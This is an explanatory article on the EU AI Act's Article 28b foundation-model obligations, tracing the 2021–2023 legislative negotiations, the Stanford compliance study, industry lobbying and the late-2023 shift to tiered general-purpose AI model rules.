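# The European Parliament's 2023 foundation-model obligations (Article 28b) and what became of them

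## From the 2021 proposal to Parliament's deal of April 2023

In 2023 the European Parliament added Article 28b to its version of the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The article placed duties directly on the developers of foundation models, meaning AI models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. The best-known examples are the models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. It also set further duties for generative AI, meaning systems intended to produce text, images, audio or video. Article 28b never became law in that form. In late 2023 Parliament and the national governments rewrote it as rules for "general-purpose AI models", which have applied since August 2025 and which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026.

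### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose most EU laws. It sends each draft to the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, and to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected. The Council and Parliament each settle on their own amended version. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in closed sessions, called trilogues, to negotiate a single text, which both institutions must approve before it becomes law.

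In the Council, the government holding the six-month presidency does the drafting. For the AI Act, that was Slovenia in late 2021, France in the first half of 2022 and the Czech Republic in the second half. In Parliament, the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees shared the work. Each named a rapporteur to lead it: Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The party groups named "shadow rapporteurs" to negotiate with them. The text these negotiators agree on goes to a vote in committee and then in the full Parliament. The result is only an opening position for the trilogues, and Article 28b never had more force than that.

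### Rules for uses, and a model without one

In April 2021 the Commission proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe four levels of risk. The proposal would have banned a few uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring by public authorities. It would have allowed high-risk uses under strict requirements, and an annex listed the main high-risk areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. Limited-risk uses would have had some transparency duties, and all other uses none. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, contrasts a company selling software to screen job applicants, which would have had to meet the strict requirements, with one selling a spam filter, which would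 not.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could draft an advertisement or summarise a contract, and it had no single purpose that would put it on any of the four risk levels. If a second company trained it further on medical text and sold the result as an aid to decisions about patients, that product would plainly be high-risk, and somebody would have to meet the requirements. The second company would know little about how OpenAI had built the model, and OpenAI would know but had never set out to make a medical device.

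Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) made nearly the same argument in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, which they sent to the Commission in August 2021 during its public consultation. The academics, from Cambridge and Valencia, supported the proposal in general. But they found it unclear whether the original developer or the downstream provider (the company that builds on someone else's model) had to comply, and they expected this to create loopholes.

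The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, had made this point a few days earlier in the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), dated 4 August. Writing for FLI, Brakel (2021) argued that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", so the law should require a risk assessment covering all of a system's intended uses and its foreseeable misuses. In the *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter*, Eryk (2021) gave the example of an AI that the rules would cover when it assessed students' performance but not when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials.

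Uuk is FLI's head of European policy, so his claim that advocates noticed the gap early is partly about his own employer's work. But the dated submissions support him, and one of them came from people outside FLI. FLI asked here for a wider assessment of each system, which falls short of a list of duties for model developers.

### The Council's drafts

The Council was the first institution to act. In November 2021, its Slovenian presidency added a new Article 52a on "general purpose AI systems" to its compromise text. Shrishak and Uuk (2022) acknowledged in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the governments had added an article on such systems, but complained that it did nothing about the harms arising from them.

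In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, published in May 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed amendments that would require developers of general-purpose systems to meet the Act's standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements as far as possible. Developers would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, keep checking for new risks, pass safety information down the supply chain and register their systems in an EU database. An outside body would check their compliance before a system went on sale. FLI's main argument, which it took from the Dutch organisation ALLAI, was that exempting the developer would put the whole burden on the hundreds of smaller firms building on the model, some of which might find compliance technically impossible.

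The French presidency moved partly in that direction. On 17 May 2022 the governments' officials discussed a French text with a new definition that also covered open-source software, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that the text would apply certain obligations to a general-purpose system if customers might use it as a high-risk system or as a component of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such systems meet all the high-risk obligations.

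Companies lobbied hard against this. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained documents from EU institutions and drew on them in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023). In one of these documents, a July 2022 submission quoted at length in the copyright newsletter *For those with promises to keep*, Google wanted the law to say that the developer of a general-purpose system is not a "provider" and that whoever modifies the system for a high-risk use takes on the responsibility. Microsoft and the Business Software Alliance made similar arguments. So did some associations that were supposed to represent start-ups, although start-ups would have inherited the liability. Two MEPs lodged a formal complaint over suspected front groups.

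The US government also sent an unsigned paper, in which it called risk-management duties for every general-purpose provider "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a supplier may not see how customers use its system. This is a fair point, and it mirrors ALLAI's. Since customers, in turn, cannot see into the model, a law that puts the whole duty on either party requires information that party does not have.

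On 6 December 2022 the governments agreed their position, the "general approach". Providers of general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses would have to meet requirements written for high-risk systems. Meyer (2023), in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, took this to mean regulation on the same footing as high-risk systems, while Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) mentions only "some requirements". The accounts probably differ because the governments left the details for later. The requirements would apply only after the Commission adopted implementing acts (detailed rules that it issues under a law already in force) specifying how each one would work for general-purpose systems. Until then, nobody could say what developers would have to do. Corporate Europe Observatory read the delay as a success for the industry's lobbying.

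The Council defined general-purpose systems as those meant to perform "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, in many contexts. Meyer reports that other critics found this definition too vague and thought the obligations placed too much legal liability on open-source projects.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the governments signed off on their text. They had spent a year drafting it, and ChatGPT had no influence on it. MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* made the same point in March 2023, when it had become common to say that ChatGPT had caught the EU unprepared, and warned politicians against rewriting AI law with every new wave of hype.

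### Parliament after ChatGPT

Parliament took up general-purpose AI later than the Council. Open Future's *IMCO-LIBE draft report* records that the co-rapporteurs' first draft, in spring 2022, contained no amendments on the subject. The draft did add systems capable of writing informative or scientific articles to the high-risk list. Presenting it on 11 May, Tudorache rejected calls to leave certain types of AI out of the law but assured makers of general-purpose systems that they "need not worry" about a regulatory burden, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*. In a draft opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee, however, Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed covering general-purpose systems, and by the summer MEPs were seriously debating the question.

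ChatGPT did not immediately change the co-rapporteurs' plans. In February 2023, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in any depth. Coulter and Mukherjee, in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, compared that remark with what the same people agreed in April. The change came in March, and on the 7th Volpicelli (2023), in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI*, described lawmakers starting over. By then, two German MEPs had given speeches drafted by ChatGPT.

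A week later, on 14 March, Tudorache and Benifei circulated a proposal. Outsiders learned of this and most other steps that spring from Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the AI Act for the Brussels news site Euractiv and regularly saw the unpublished drafts. According to Bertuzzi's account, which Meyer relays, the co-rapporteurs wanted outside auditors to examine a general-purpose system's performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can understand how it works). Developers would have to look for biases in their training data and document the risks they could not remove. A company that substantially modified a general-purpose system would count as the provider of a high-risk system.

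In that draft all this applied to "general-purpose AI", which the co-rapporteurs defined as a system trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Members then split the category in two, and three months after the draft, Parliament's text defined a foundation model in nearly the same words.

The vagueness that critics had found in the Council's definition was a reason to split the category. A speech recogniser that a small firm sells to several industries performs a generally applicable function, as does GPT-4, so strict duties for the whole category would fall on both. Bertuzzi reported on 23 March that a compromise was forming, with a stricter regime for foundation models and more basic obligations for the rest. Members also wanted to catch problems at their source. According to Gstrein and colleagues, Kai Zenner, Voss's digital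 policy adviser, has explained that Parliament was thinking of the whole value chain, because a developer can deal with a bias in a language model early on, whatever product the model ends up in.

It was harder to decide exactly how to separate foundation models from other general-purpose AI. Bertuzzi's report of 23 March said that foundation models learn from labelled data and other general-purpose systems from unlabelled data. This is roughly backwards, since developers train large language models mostly on unlabelled text. *For those with promises to keep* suggests that the reporters may have mixed something up. By the time of the deal, the distinction was based on breadth. Technology's Legal Edge's *AI Act the European way forward* (2023), a digest by the law firm DLA Piper, describes foundation models as a sub-category of general-purpose AI, trained on broad data and able to do a wide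 range of tasks, including ones their developers never planned for.

Pressure for strict rules was building outside Parliament. On 13 April, researchers including Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute published a brief with 57 further signatories. According to Mozilla Foundation's summary, *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, they argued that the EU should regulate general-purpose AI across its whole life cycle and not exempt the original developers. FLI had also published its open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of powerful AI. On 17 April, twelve MEPs from five party groups, including the co-rapporteurs and Voss, responded to the letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They distanced themselves from its "more alarmist statements" but shared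 its core message, and they committed to "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act.

By then, members of Parliament mostly disagreed about how far the rules should go. Mangin reports in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position* that some would have preferred a separate law. Others wanted to ban ChatGPT or class it as high-risk. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, told Reuters that she welcomed the final compromise because it did neither and instead set requirements for transparency and quality.

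### Copyright, and the deal of 27 April

Tudorache and Benifei proposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material on 17 April, the day of the MEPs' letter, according to four sources who had been in the meetings and spoke to Coulter and Mukherjee. The duty became public days later, together with the deal. Getty Images had already sued over the use of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Voss, who a year earlier had been urging colleagues not to hinder the development of AI, wanted to go further and make developers ask rights holders for permission before using their work. The others rejected this as too restrictive for a young industry, and disclosure won support across the parties.

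It is less certain when the copyright duty entered the written draft. A meeting on 19 April was supposed to finalise an agreement but became a technical discussion of the general-purpose rules, and the committees had to postpone their vote of 26 April. Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) reported that a revised text circulated the day after the meeting. The duty may already have been in that text. It was very probably in the draft before 27 April, because Bertuzzi, in his account of the final agreement, identifies a different change as the only significant late one to this part of the text.

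Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament's political groups reached an agreement on 27 April 2023. All of them would support it without tabling rival amendments, except that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) kept some freedom on biometrics. The groups confirmed the stricter obligations for foundation models. Under a late change, developers of generative models would have to design and develop them in accordance with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. It was unclear what this would require in practice. *For those with promises to keep* describes looking for an explanation on Twitter and finding none.

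The hard bargaining was over other provisions. Members had floated a ban on AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications, but dropped it when the EPP objected. In return, the EPP accepted a wider ban on biometric identification. The earlier draft prohibited only real-time use, while the deal also banned searching recordings afterwards, except by police for serious crimes and with a judge's prior approval. Systems in the listed high-risk areas would count as high-risk only if they also posed a significant risk of harm. The Greens obtained a provision on AI used in energy grids and water systems if it threatens severe environmental damage, and the centre-left had the recommender systems of very large online platforms classed as high-risk.

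Bertuzzi mentions no concession that anyone made to secure or block the foundation-model rules. Tudorache said he was "positively surprised" at how easily members had converged on them. He had an interest in saying so, but the twelve signatures of 17 April support his account. The signatories, negotiators from the EPP to the Greens and two from the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists, had publicly promised such rules ten days before the deal.

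The two committees adopted the text on 11 May by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). The new duties were in Article 28b. Taylor Wessing notes that this article brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time and applied regardless of the risk category of the eventual use. The governments had left the content of the requirements to later Commission acts, but MEPs wrote it into the law itself, a difference that the Council of the EU (2023) pointed out in a note to its delegations later that year. The full Parliament adopted the position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

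## What Article 28b required and whether developers could meet it

Article 28b, which has four paragraphs, is Amendment 399 in Parliament's position of 14 June 2023. The full text of the position is on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database. Anyone could have checked whether developers met some of the article's duties by looking at a public register. Other duties, including those most directly about safety, depended on words such as "appropriate", which the article did not define.

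### Which models the article covered

Paragraph 1 required the provider of a foundation model to comply with the whole article before putting the model on the market or into service. This applied whether the provider sold the model by itself, built it into a product, offered access over the internet or gave it away under an open-source licence. Parliament exempted most other open-source AI components from the Act, but expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption.

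The duties also did not depend on a model's size. The definition of a foundation model mentioned training "at scale" without giving a figure, and Article 28b had no tier for the most powerful models. Parliament came close to creating one when it defined "large training runs" as the production of a powerful model with computing resources "above a very high threshold". The AI Office, a new EU body, would have issued guidelines on the threshold and kept a record of known runs, but a developer that crossed it would have had no additional duties.

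Parliament exempted only narrow models, meaning those that developers cannot adapt to a wide range of tasks. It set out this exemption in recital 60g, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. It also explained there that foundation models needed their own rules because downstream providers are in a weak position, with no control over how developers build the models. Parliament added that the new rules did not make foundation models high-risk systems. The Council had wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but MEPs wrote a separate, shorter list.

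### Seven duties for every foundation model

Paragraph 2 first required the provider to show that, before and during development, it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee, both to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The provider also had to document whatever risks remained. Manufacturers have long had to assess their products for dangers to health and safety, but it is much harder to show that a language model's risks to democracy have gone down. The article did not specify how to measure those risks or how much reduction would be enough.

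The second duty was to use only datasets that the provider had subjected to "appropriate data governance measures", in particular checks on whether the sources were suitable and free of bias. Taken literally, this applied to every dataset that went into a model, including text collected from billions of web pages.

The third duty, the most ambitious, required providers to design the model to achieve "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity" throughout its life. In 2023, researchers could inspect every number inside an open language model but explain only fragments of its behaviour. Parliament seems to have known that these models were hard to interpret, since it excluded narrow models because of their "greater interpretability", but it still required an appropriate level of interpretability.

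Article 28b did not settle which meaning of "corrigibility" applied. In AI safety research, a corrigible system lets its operators correct it or switch it off and does not try to stop them. In ordinary English, "corrigible" means only that something can be put right. A company might have argued that it complied because it could fix faults by retraining the model. A regulator using the research meaning would have wanted evidence of how the model behaves when people try to change it.

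Providers would have assessed these qualities through "appropriate methods such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts". In their draft of March 2023, the co-rapporteurs had wanted outside auditors to examine general-purpose systems. The adopted text mentions independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, so developers would largely have assessed themselves. Parliament explained in recital 60h that methods for third-party auditing were still under development and there was too little expertise.

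The fourth duty, on energy, required developers to use applicable standards to reduce energy use and waste once such standards existed. No other duty in the article had to wait for standards. Developers also had to build models so that their energy and resource consumption could be measured and logged.

The fifth duty required the provider to draw up "extensive technical documentation" and understandable instructions, so that downstream providers could meet their own obligations. This was meant to address a problem critics had raised since 2021, that the company responsible for a high-risk product might know little about the model inside it. Under Article 28(2), if somebody built a foundation model directly into a high-risk system, the original developer also had to supply information about the model's capabilities and, where necessary, technical access or other help. A firm selling a medical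 product based on GPT-4 could have invoked this against OpenAI. For models offered as an online service, Parliament expected developers to keep cooperating for as long as they provided the service.

Sixth, the provider needed a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures to ensure it complied. Parliament allowed "the possibility to experiment" in setting one up but did not explain what this permitted.

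The seventh duty, registration, was the most precise. Each foundation model had to go into an EU database, and an annex listed what the entry had to contain. Besides names and addresses, the provider had to describe:

- the data sources it had used;
- the model's capabilities and limitations;
- the foreseeable risks, the measures against them, and the reasons why it could not remove the rest;
- the computing power and training time;
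- the model's performance, including on public benchmarks;
- the results of internal and external testing;
- the EU countries in which the model was available.

The annex did not specify how much detail a description needed. Still, a regulator could have seen immediately whether a company had disclosed its computing power, but not whether its model had an "appropriate level" of corrigibility.

Parliament's one general yardstick for paragraph 2 was that providers had to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", including technical standards and the latest methods of measurement. A regulator could therefore have compared a developer with its more careful competitors. This comparison helps where good practice exists, as in cybersecurity, but much less where nobody has yet worked out what good practice is.

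Under paragraph 3, providers had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after releasing the model.

### Three more duties for generative AI

Paragraph 4 applied to providers of foundation models used in systems "specifically intended to generate" content such as complex text, images, audio or video. It also covered any provider that specialised a foundation model into such a system. So a company that adapted somebody else's model to write insurance letters could have taken on these duties itself.

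The first was to follow the transparency rule in Article 52(1), under which people must know that they are dealing with an AI system. In recital 60g Parliament described something broader, transparency about the fact that an AI system had generated the content. If a user copies a chatbot's answer into an email, for example, the recipient does not know where the text came from, even though the user does. Informing the user would have required a notice on the screen, while identifying the content might have required a watermark, a hidden signal that travels with the text or image.

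The second duty was the late addition from April, now worded more carefully than the version that had puzzled observers. Providers had to train the model, and where applicable design it, to ensure "adequate safeguards" against output that breaks EU law, in line with the state of the art and with respect for freedom of expression. No developer could have delivered a model that never produces illegal content, and the duty did not require one. But companies had to judge for themselves how many lawful answers a filter could block before it interfered too much with expression.

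Third, providers had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of training data protected by copyright. They did not have to list every work or get permission from rights holders, though Voss had wanted permission to be required. But to write the summary, developers had to know which material was protected. Copyright in Europe arises without registration, so there is no register where a company could check whether a web page is protected.

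### Enforcement, fines and standards

Each member state would have named one supervisory authority to enforce these obligations, with the powers that EU product law already gives to market surveillance bodies. In a cross-border case, the authority of the country where the infringement took place would have led. That country would be hard to identify for a chatbot available in all 27 member states. Parliament also wanted authorities to be able to investigate together if a foundation model posed a risk to at least 45 million people in more than one country.

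The AI Office that Parliament proposed would have been an independent body in Brussels. It would have coordinated joint investigations, monitored foundation models and held regular talks with their developers about compliance. National authorities would have had the power to impose fines.

A provider that broke Article 28b risked a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum for using a prohibited form of AI was much larger, at €40 million or 7%. For any company with a turnover under €500 million, the €10 million limit applied, so a start-up could in theory have been fined more than its annual revenue. But authorities had to consider a provider's size when they set the amount, especially for small firms and start-ups.

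Technical standards would have supplied most of the detail that the vague duties lacked. Under EU product law, the Commission asks the European standards organisations to write detailed specifications, known as harmonised standards. Following them is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that does so complies with the parts of the law the standards cover. Parliament extended this system to Article 28b and gave the Commission two months from the Act's entry into force to request standards for every requirement. If the standards organisations refused or took too long, the Commission could write "common specifications" itself.

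Parliament therefore left much of the detail to others, as the Council had done. But the duties Parliament proposed, apart from the one on energy standards, would have applied even without standards. Developers would then have had to decide what level of interpretability was appropriate, and would have risked a fine if a regulator disagreed.

### The Stanford study of June 2023

The day after Parliament's vote, researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which estimated how far developers were from complying. They counted 22 requirements on foundation-model providers in Parliament's text, more than the number of duties in Article 28b, mainly because they counted the items in the registration entry separately. They scored ten providers, each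 represented by its flagship model, from 0 to 4 on the 12 requirements they could assess from public information, for a maximum score of 48.

The law did not explain how to judge compliance, so *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* set its own criteria. On risk, a developer could earn one point each for listing the risks, listing its countermeasures, describing how well these worked, and justifying why it could not remove the remaining risks. No provider earned the last point. The two lead authors scored everything independently, then settled the final marks with their co-authors. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The criteria were therefore clear enough for two people to apply in much the same way, although both had helped to write them.

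BLOOM, an open-source model from the BigScience project led by the company Hugging Face, came first with 36 points. The Decoder reported that GPT-NeoX, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, came second with 29. Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023) reports scores of 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reports 7 points for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and 5 for the German company Aleph Alpha. Every provider fell short of a full score, though "flunk" is too strong a word because the law did not yet exist.

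The scores mostly reflect how much a company had published. A developer could have earned three of the four points on risk by admitting that its countermeasures worked badly, and a careful developer that published nothing would have earned none. Anthropic's 7 points are good evidence that a regulator reading its public documents in June 2023 would have learned little of what Parliament wanted companies to register, but they provide little evidence that Claude was more dangerous than LLaMA.

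Developers did worst on four subjects: copyrighted data, energy, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. Scores also varied with how openly developers released their models. EleutherAI received 19 of 20 points for disclosing its data and computing resources, while Google received 11 of 12 on deployment requirements, such as documentation for downstream providers. Bommasani and colleagues thought this made sense. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see and limit what customers do with it, but may treat its training data as a trade secret or a legal liability. A group that publishes its model usually documents the data and computing resources behind it, but loses control over how the model is used.

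They nevertheless concluded that developers could comply. Taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement gives a total of 42 out of 48. They argued that many providers could reach the high 30s or 40s through meaningful but plausible changes, and that the work was often minimal compared with building the model.

The calculation shows that the two developers had between them already done most of what the 12 requirements involved. A single organisation might not be able to do it all, because the two earned their points under opposite release strategies. OpenAI's obstacles were mainly commercial and legal, since it could have disclosed its data sources and computing power but chose not to. BigScience could have improved its documentation, but it had no practical way to control where people used a model they had already downloaded. The case that developers could comply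 is therefore stronger for closed models than for open ones.

The study also covers only about half of the requirements. The researchers left out some trivial ones, such as the provider's name, but also several of the hardest: the "appropriate levels" in the third duty, the safeguards against illegal output and the quality management system. They acknowledged in a footnote that their scores understate the difficulty of complying with all 22. They also stressed they were not offering a legal interpretation, and Daniel Zhang, one of the four, repeated to Tech Brew that the draft did not specify how to evaluate compliance. The study suggests that companies could have met the disclosure duties in 2023. It remained unclear whether they could have met the substantive ones, because nobody knew what would count as compliance.

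### Objections in the summer of 2023

Fortune (2023) reported that on 30 June more than 150 executives asked the EU to reconsider. In their open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, they complained that Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". They predicted disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks, and warned that innovative companies and investors would leave Europe. They did not estimate the costs. The signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom, three founders of the new French developer Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

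Tudorache replied that the signatories had not read the text properly, according to Information Age's *EU AI Act met with claims of stifled innovation*. He had a point. The signatories wanted the law to enforce a duty of care in developing models, the labelling of AI-generated content, and safety testing before release. Article 28b already required risk mitigation and testing before release, and it had a transparency rule for generative AI, though this did not clearly require labelling. Many signatories ran retailers, manufacturers and banks, which were more likely to build on a foundation model than to train one, and the documentation duty was meant to help such companies.

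This reply did not address another argument in the letter. The signatories thought that lawmakers knew too little about the risks and uses of generative AI to fix duties in a statute, and they wanted the law to state broad principles that an EU-level body of experts would apply and update. Parliament's AI Office could advise and monitor but not write the rules, so it was not such a body. The signatories' description of Article 28b as "rigid" is less convincing, because an "appropriate level" of safety is a very broad principle. A better complaint would have been that Parliament attached fines to principles before anyone had worked out what they meant.

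Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, also signed. For lawyers, the words "regardless of their use cases" raised a structural question, because the Act was supposed to regulate AI according to the risk of each use. Parliament had answered in recital 60g that downstream companies cannot correct what they do not control, so some duties have to fall on the developer before anyone knows the use. That justifies duties on documentation, data and testing. It is a weaker reason for applying the same duties to every foundation model, since the harm a flaw can do depends partly on how capable the model is and how many people rely on it.

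Open-source developers had most reason to object to this uniformity. Parliament required even developers of free models to have a quality management system and keep records accessible for ten years. As a concession, recital 60f said that a developer that handed over the model with extensive information about its data and development would not have to keep assisting downstream providers. The Stanford scores suggest that open projects were well placed on disclosure, with BLOOM and GPT-NeoX in the top two places. But a small research group would still have faced the cost of the paperwork.

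Others found the article too weak in places. Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers to disclose how people use their models, for instance for medical advice or legal documents, which Article 28b did not require. They suggested limiting such requirements to the most influential providers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does with its special duties for very large online platforms. They also called for stronger duties on deployment and warned that enforcement would fail unless authorities had enough technical staff. Parliament had partly addressed staffing by requiring member states to give their authorities permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI. It made no similar provision for usage data, and its only provision for the largest models was the AI Office's record of large training runs.

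## How the negotiations of late 2023 rewrote the duties

Parliament had voted to impose the same duties on every foundation model, but by October 2023 its negotiators were ready to concentrate on the most powerful ones. On 23 October, the day before the fifth trilogue, Tudorache told Euronews that he saw no scenario in which the rules would disappear from the law. Fleming-Jones reported in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* that Tudorache expected the institutions to narrow the range of models covered and was looking for technical criteria to do it, which would have to include ChatGPT.

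### Two tiers, and the breakdown

At the trilogue on 24 October, the institutions moved towards a tiered approach, with stricter obligations for the most powerful models. Taylor Wessing notes that these would mainly have affected leading developers outside Europe.

Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on 5 November. Every provider of a foundation model would have to document the model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of "high-impact" models would also have to register them in the EU database, assess their systemic risks and accept audits. The draft did not settle which models were high-impact. The Council wanted the Commission to decide this within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself. On 8 November, the co-rapporteurs sent other MEPs a first set of criteria in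 reply to the Spanish draft.

Then France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing reports that they objected on 9 November in the Telecommunications Working Party, a Council committee of national officials, and that Parliament's representatives walked out two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) dates the breakdown to 10 November. The objection and the walkout probably happened at separate meetings, since Parliament has no seat on a Council working party.

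### "Mandatory self-regulation"

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper. They argued that the risks of AI come from how people apply it, not from the technology itself, so the Act should regulate general-purpose AI systems and their uses but not the underlying models. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, developers would follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets on their models, including intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would draw up guidelines. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation", but Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reports that the EU would introduce sanctions only after systematic breaches of the code and an impact assessment. An anonymous Parliament official called the paper "a declaration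 of war".

The governments had a reasonable starting point, because the Commission had designed the Act around uses. In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that models are products too, since companies such as OpenAI charge for access to them. Like Parliament, FLI argued that a firm building an application cannot undo biases in the original training data. It added that no one can properly test a model for cybersecurity, interpretability and predictability by examining only the finished application.

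The three governments had already conceded part of this by proposing data sheets, which would have been pointless unless other companies needed information that only the model's developer had. The disagreement was therefore largely about whether anyone could force developers to provide this information, and whether developers should have to do more than fill in a data sheet. FLI pointed out that the Commission had been unable to stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving the EU's voluntary code on disinformation. It added that developers already widely used such data sheets, known as model cards, which rely on the developer's own assessment.

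FLI's reply supports rules for all models better than it supports a tiered approach, because small models pass on the biases in their training data just as large ones do.

### Lobbying on both sides

The developers Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France had much to gain from the governments' proposal. Both feared that regulation would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. Aleph Alpha had recently secured a $500 million funding commitment, and three of Mistral's founders had signed the executives' letter in June. AIPressRoom's *EU 'final' talks to fix AI rules to run into second day*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes a concerted push, led by Mistral, to exempt foundation models entirely.

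Taylor Wessing and Verfassungsblog both say that the governments changed course under pressure from these companies. Neither describes the meetings or messages involved, so both are better evidence of what the companies wanted than of how much influence the companies had. The governments also had their own reasons to protect two of the few European companies in the field.

American firms also lobbied. On 27 November, six industry groups, including the Business Software Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, complained to the negotiators about unclear definitions, asked for "co-regulation" and opposed additional copyright requirements.

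On the other side, the European Digital SME Alliance, speaking for 45,000 enterprises, objected to shifting the burden onto companies that build applications. Amnesty International's secretary general, Agnès Callamard, urged the three governments on 27 November to stop delaying the law. The next day, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that an Act without foundation models would be "a historic failure". FLI had campaigned for rules on general-purpose AI since 2021, but the SME Alliance had a different interest, because its members would have to comply with any duties the developers avoided.

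### The Commission's compromise and the December session

The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November, the day after the joint paper. It kept two tiers but replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". All providers would document their models using model cards, and providers of models that posed a "systemic risk" would have additional duties. The Commission would initially measure that risk by computing power. Codes of practice would help companies comply. Taylor Wessing notes that the text did not mention sanctions.

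Parliament's negotiators accepted the idea of a code, provided the Act also contained basic obligations for all models and binding rules for those with systemic risk. According to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, they wanted the binding rules to cover cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental standards. But at a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. National ambassadors were due to discuss a revised negotiating mandate on 1 December.

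By 6 December, the text under negotiation was much closer to Parliament's demands. The European Commission's leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) required providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and tampering, and report their energy consumption. The exemption for open-source models was still partly in brackets, which mark unsettled wording.

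The last trilogue began at 3 pm that day. The negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI before suspending the talks 22 hours later. When they resumed, they mostly discussed prohibited practices and national security, and they reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight on 8 December. Agence Europe counted more than 37 hours of talks in total.

The Act includes the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but gives them a different role. A provider can follow a code to show that it complies with the Act, and otherwise must show this in another way. The draft of 6 December would have required the Commission to approve these alternatives, at least for models with systemic risk. The final Act requires only that the Commission assess them.

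### The 10^25 threshold

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the new rules in Articles 51 to 56 and Annexes XI to XIII. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model falls into the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP) in total, where each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

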